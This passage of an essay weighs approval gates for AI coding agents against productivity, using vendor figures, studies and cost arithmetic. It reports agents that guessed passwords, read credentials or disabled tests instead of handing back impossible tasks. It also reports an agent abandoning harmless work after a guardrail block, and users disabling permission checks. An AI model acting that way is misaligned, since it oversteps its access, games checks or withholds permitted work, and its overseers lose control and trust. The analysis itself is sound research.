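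The limit on denials exists because some agents don't give up when they should. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) took repair tasks that agents could solve and made them impossible, for example by making the source code read-only, so the right response was to hand the task to a person. Across eight model configurations and 19,371 runs, agents gathered enough evidence that they were stuck but often kept trying. Some guessed administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had that evidence.

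If a gate wrongly blocks the only safe way to do a task, the agent may try something more dangerous. The researchers found two additions that helped without retraining the model: a tool for handing the task to a person and a monitor in the surrounding software.

An agent can also give up too early. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent, and reviewers compared its runs with and without them. They credited the guardrails with 129 safety gains, but in 55 runs the agent left some harmless work unfinished. The researchers' main remaining problem was getting the agent to continue safely after a guardrail had stopped it. Suppose a user asks for three changes and the gate rightly blocks one. If the agent abandons all three, the user also loses the two changes the gate didn't block.

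### The vendors' productivity figures

The most favourable figures come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, those who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

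When Anthropic published the 25% figure, people were using auto mode because they or their employers had chosen it, not because they had been randomly assigned to it. They may already have been the heaviest users of agents, and heavy use alone could raise the number of pull requests. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft that linked adopting coding agents to a sustained rise in merged pull requests, regardless of the approval setting. Pull requests also vary in size and usefulness, so 25% more of them doesn't mean 25% more finished work.

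The ninefold figure is easier to believe, because removing prompts makes interruptions rarer almost by definition. But it measures how long the agent runs, not how much sooner the developer gets a working result. Developers' impressions can't reliably show whether results come sooner either. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down while the developers believed they were working faster.

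The payroll software company Gusto found an auto mode denial in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but it establishes neither point because Gusto doesn't report how many denials were correct. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, mistakes alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions of about 26 tool calls each. One Gusto engineer said the few blocks he had seen made sense, which is encouraging but covers only his sessions.

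The gains are still plausible. A developer at the self-driving technology company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. A gate that required approval for every command would have stopped that run within minutes. The vendors' figures are good evidence that fewer approval prompts allow longer runs, but only weak evidence of how much more useful work gets done.

### Independent measurements

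Independent researchers have measured some of the work lost to blocking. In *Shall We Approve?*, the agent in Claude Code safely completed 44.0% of SABER tasks with auto mode, run with a substituted classifier, and 54.1% with YoloFS, which never blocks a command. Some of that difference reflects real protection, because auto mode also had fewer harmful outcomes. The comparison is also imperfect because YoloFS lets the agent undo its changes. On *Ajar*'s office tasks, auto mode reduced completion by only 3.4 points.

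CAPER's approvals added a modest delay. The agent needed about ten per task, which took very roughly 40 seconds in total, including the container work, and only one approval in 20 took longer than 6.4 seconds. Nobody would notice this in a run that lasts hours, but it might well annoy a developer watching the agent fix a typo. The researchers did not report a delay for auto mode, so the vendors' claims about its speed still lack an independent check.

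Automatic review also uses tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. In the same evaluation, auto mode's classifier cost up to 5.5 cents per task, compared with 0.35 cents for the agent. The classifier's figure is an upper estimate because it ignores savings from reusing earlier text, and the agent ran on an unusually cheap model. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user complains that the automatic reviewer took far more turns than the models they had selected. This is a single complaint, and a turn of review may be short. But 39% of respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues often reached a usage limit before finishing a task, so extra usage can interrupt work. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier.

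Reducing prompts doesn't necessarily save people time. In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but total time wasn't reliably lower once the time spent writing the rules was included. The rules might have saved time over several weeks, but the experiment covered only one simulated day.

A well-placed check can even save time. If an agent misreads a request at step 3 of 30 and the user checks only at the end, the 27 steps after it may have to be redone. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they minimize the expected total time, including the time to find and repair errors. In an experiment with 48 people, these checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

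That experiment didn't use coding tasks, and its participants looked for errors in the agent's work instead of deciding whether to permit an action. A more reliable agent would also make fewer errors for the checks to catch, so the checks would save less time. Even so, the result shows that $c$ isn't always a pure loss. If a prompt before a database migration reveals that the agent has misunderstood the task, the developer recovers the time spent on the prompt.

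Permission prompts are also only part of supervising an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Reviewing code they had not written was the activity most often rated that demanding, at 59%. Developers would still have to do this review if a gate never blocked a legitimate action, and an agent that runs all night gives them more code to review.

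### How friction leads people to switch the checks off

If a gate interrupts people too often, they find ways around it. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in `bypassPermissions` mode, which turns off almost all checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Others left the prompts on but wrote rules that made them nearly useless. Nearly half of active command-line users had a handwritten allow rule for shell commands, and most of those users had very broad rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow whole interpreters. Those are probably percentages of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote an allow rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with these rules was growing by about five percentage points every five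 weeks.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its restrictions off.

Some sessions in `bypassPermissions` presumably ran in isolated containers, where Anthropic suggests using it, so not all of these people were being careless. The figures also don't show that prompts caused the switch, though Gusto says permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards it. Anthropic also published the figures while arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. Still, the trend is hard to explain if most users thought the prompts were worth answering.

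A stricter gate can stop fewer dangerous actions overall if users turn it off more often. Suppose a strict gate catches 95% of dangerous actions, but users turn it off in a quarter of sessions. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, the gate stops 71% of them. A milder gate that catches 83% and is turned off in only 5% of sessions stops 79%. The stricter gate would still score higher in any test where users had to leave both gates on.

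Wu and colleagues found little sign that people who turn off a gate protect themselves in some other way. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. An organization can prevent users from switching to `bypassPermissions`, but then it has to accept the lost time or find a less disruptive gate. Engineers at Nuro disliked answering prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. Before auto mode existed, one engineer there started building a tool to approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and send the sensitive ones to a person.

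### Rare losses that saved time can't repay

The strongest objection to reducing friction is that it reliably saves a little time but risks a rare loss that may be permanent. If fewer prompts save a developer ten minutes a day, at $100 an hour, that is worth about $3,700 over a year of 220 working days. A single $50,000 loss would cancel more than 13 years of those savings.

For a team of 20 developers, the same loss would cancel only about eight months of savings, so a large company might reasonably accept the risk. But this reasoning works only if the company survives the loss. A small business that loses its only copy of its customer records may close before later savings can make up for it. Even a 1% chance of such a loss each year adds up to nearly 10% over ten years. The average loss is the same whether ten companies each lose a tenth of their value or one of them closes, but the owner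 of the company that closes would not consider those outcomes equal.

Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users act on this objection. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call himself. He thinks the time saved has to be weighed against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Engineers at Nuro use deny rules to block recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything inside it.

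The objection justifies a lot of friction only for the few actions, out of thousands, that could cause such a loss. Even for those, approval prompts aren't reliable, because a developer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would still approve most disastrous actions. A deny rule or a credential that can't delete anything is better than a prompt in those cases.

The possible loss can also change. If a tested backup reduces the cost of a deleted database from 50,000 dollars to 500, the threshold for blocking rises from 0.01% to about 1%, and the agent can do much more without interruption. Developers seem to agree. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, developers wanted agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of the responses. But a backup doesn't help if the agent has published customer data, so the threshold for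 those actions stays the same.
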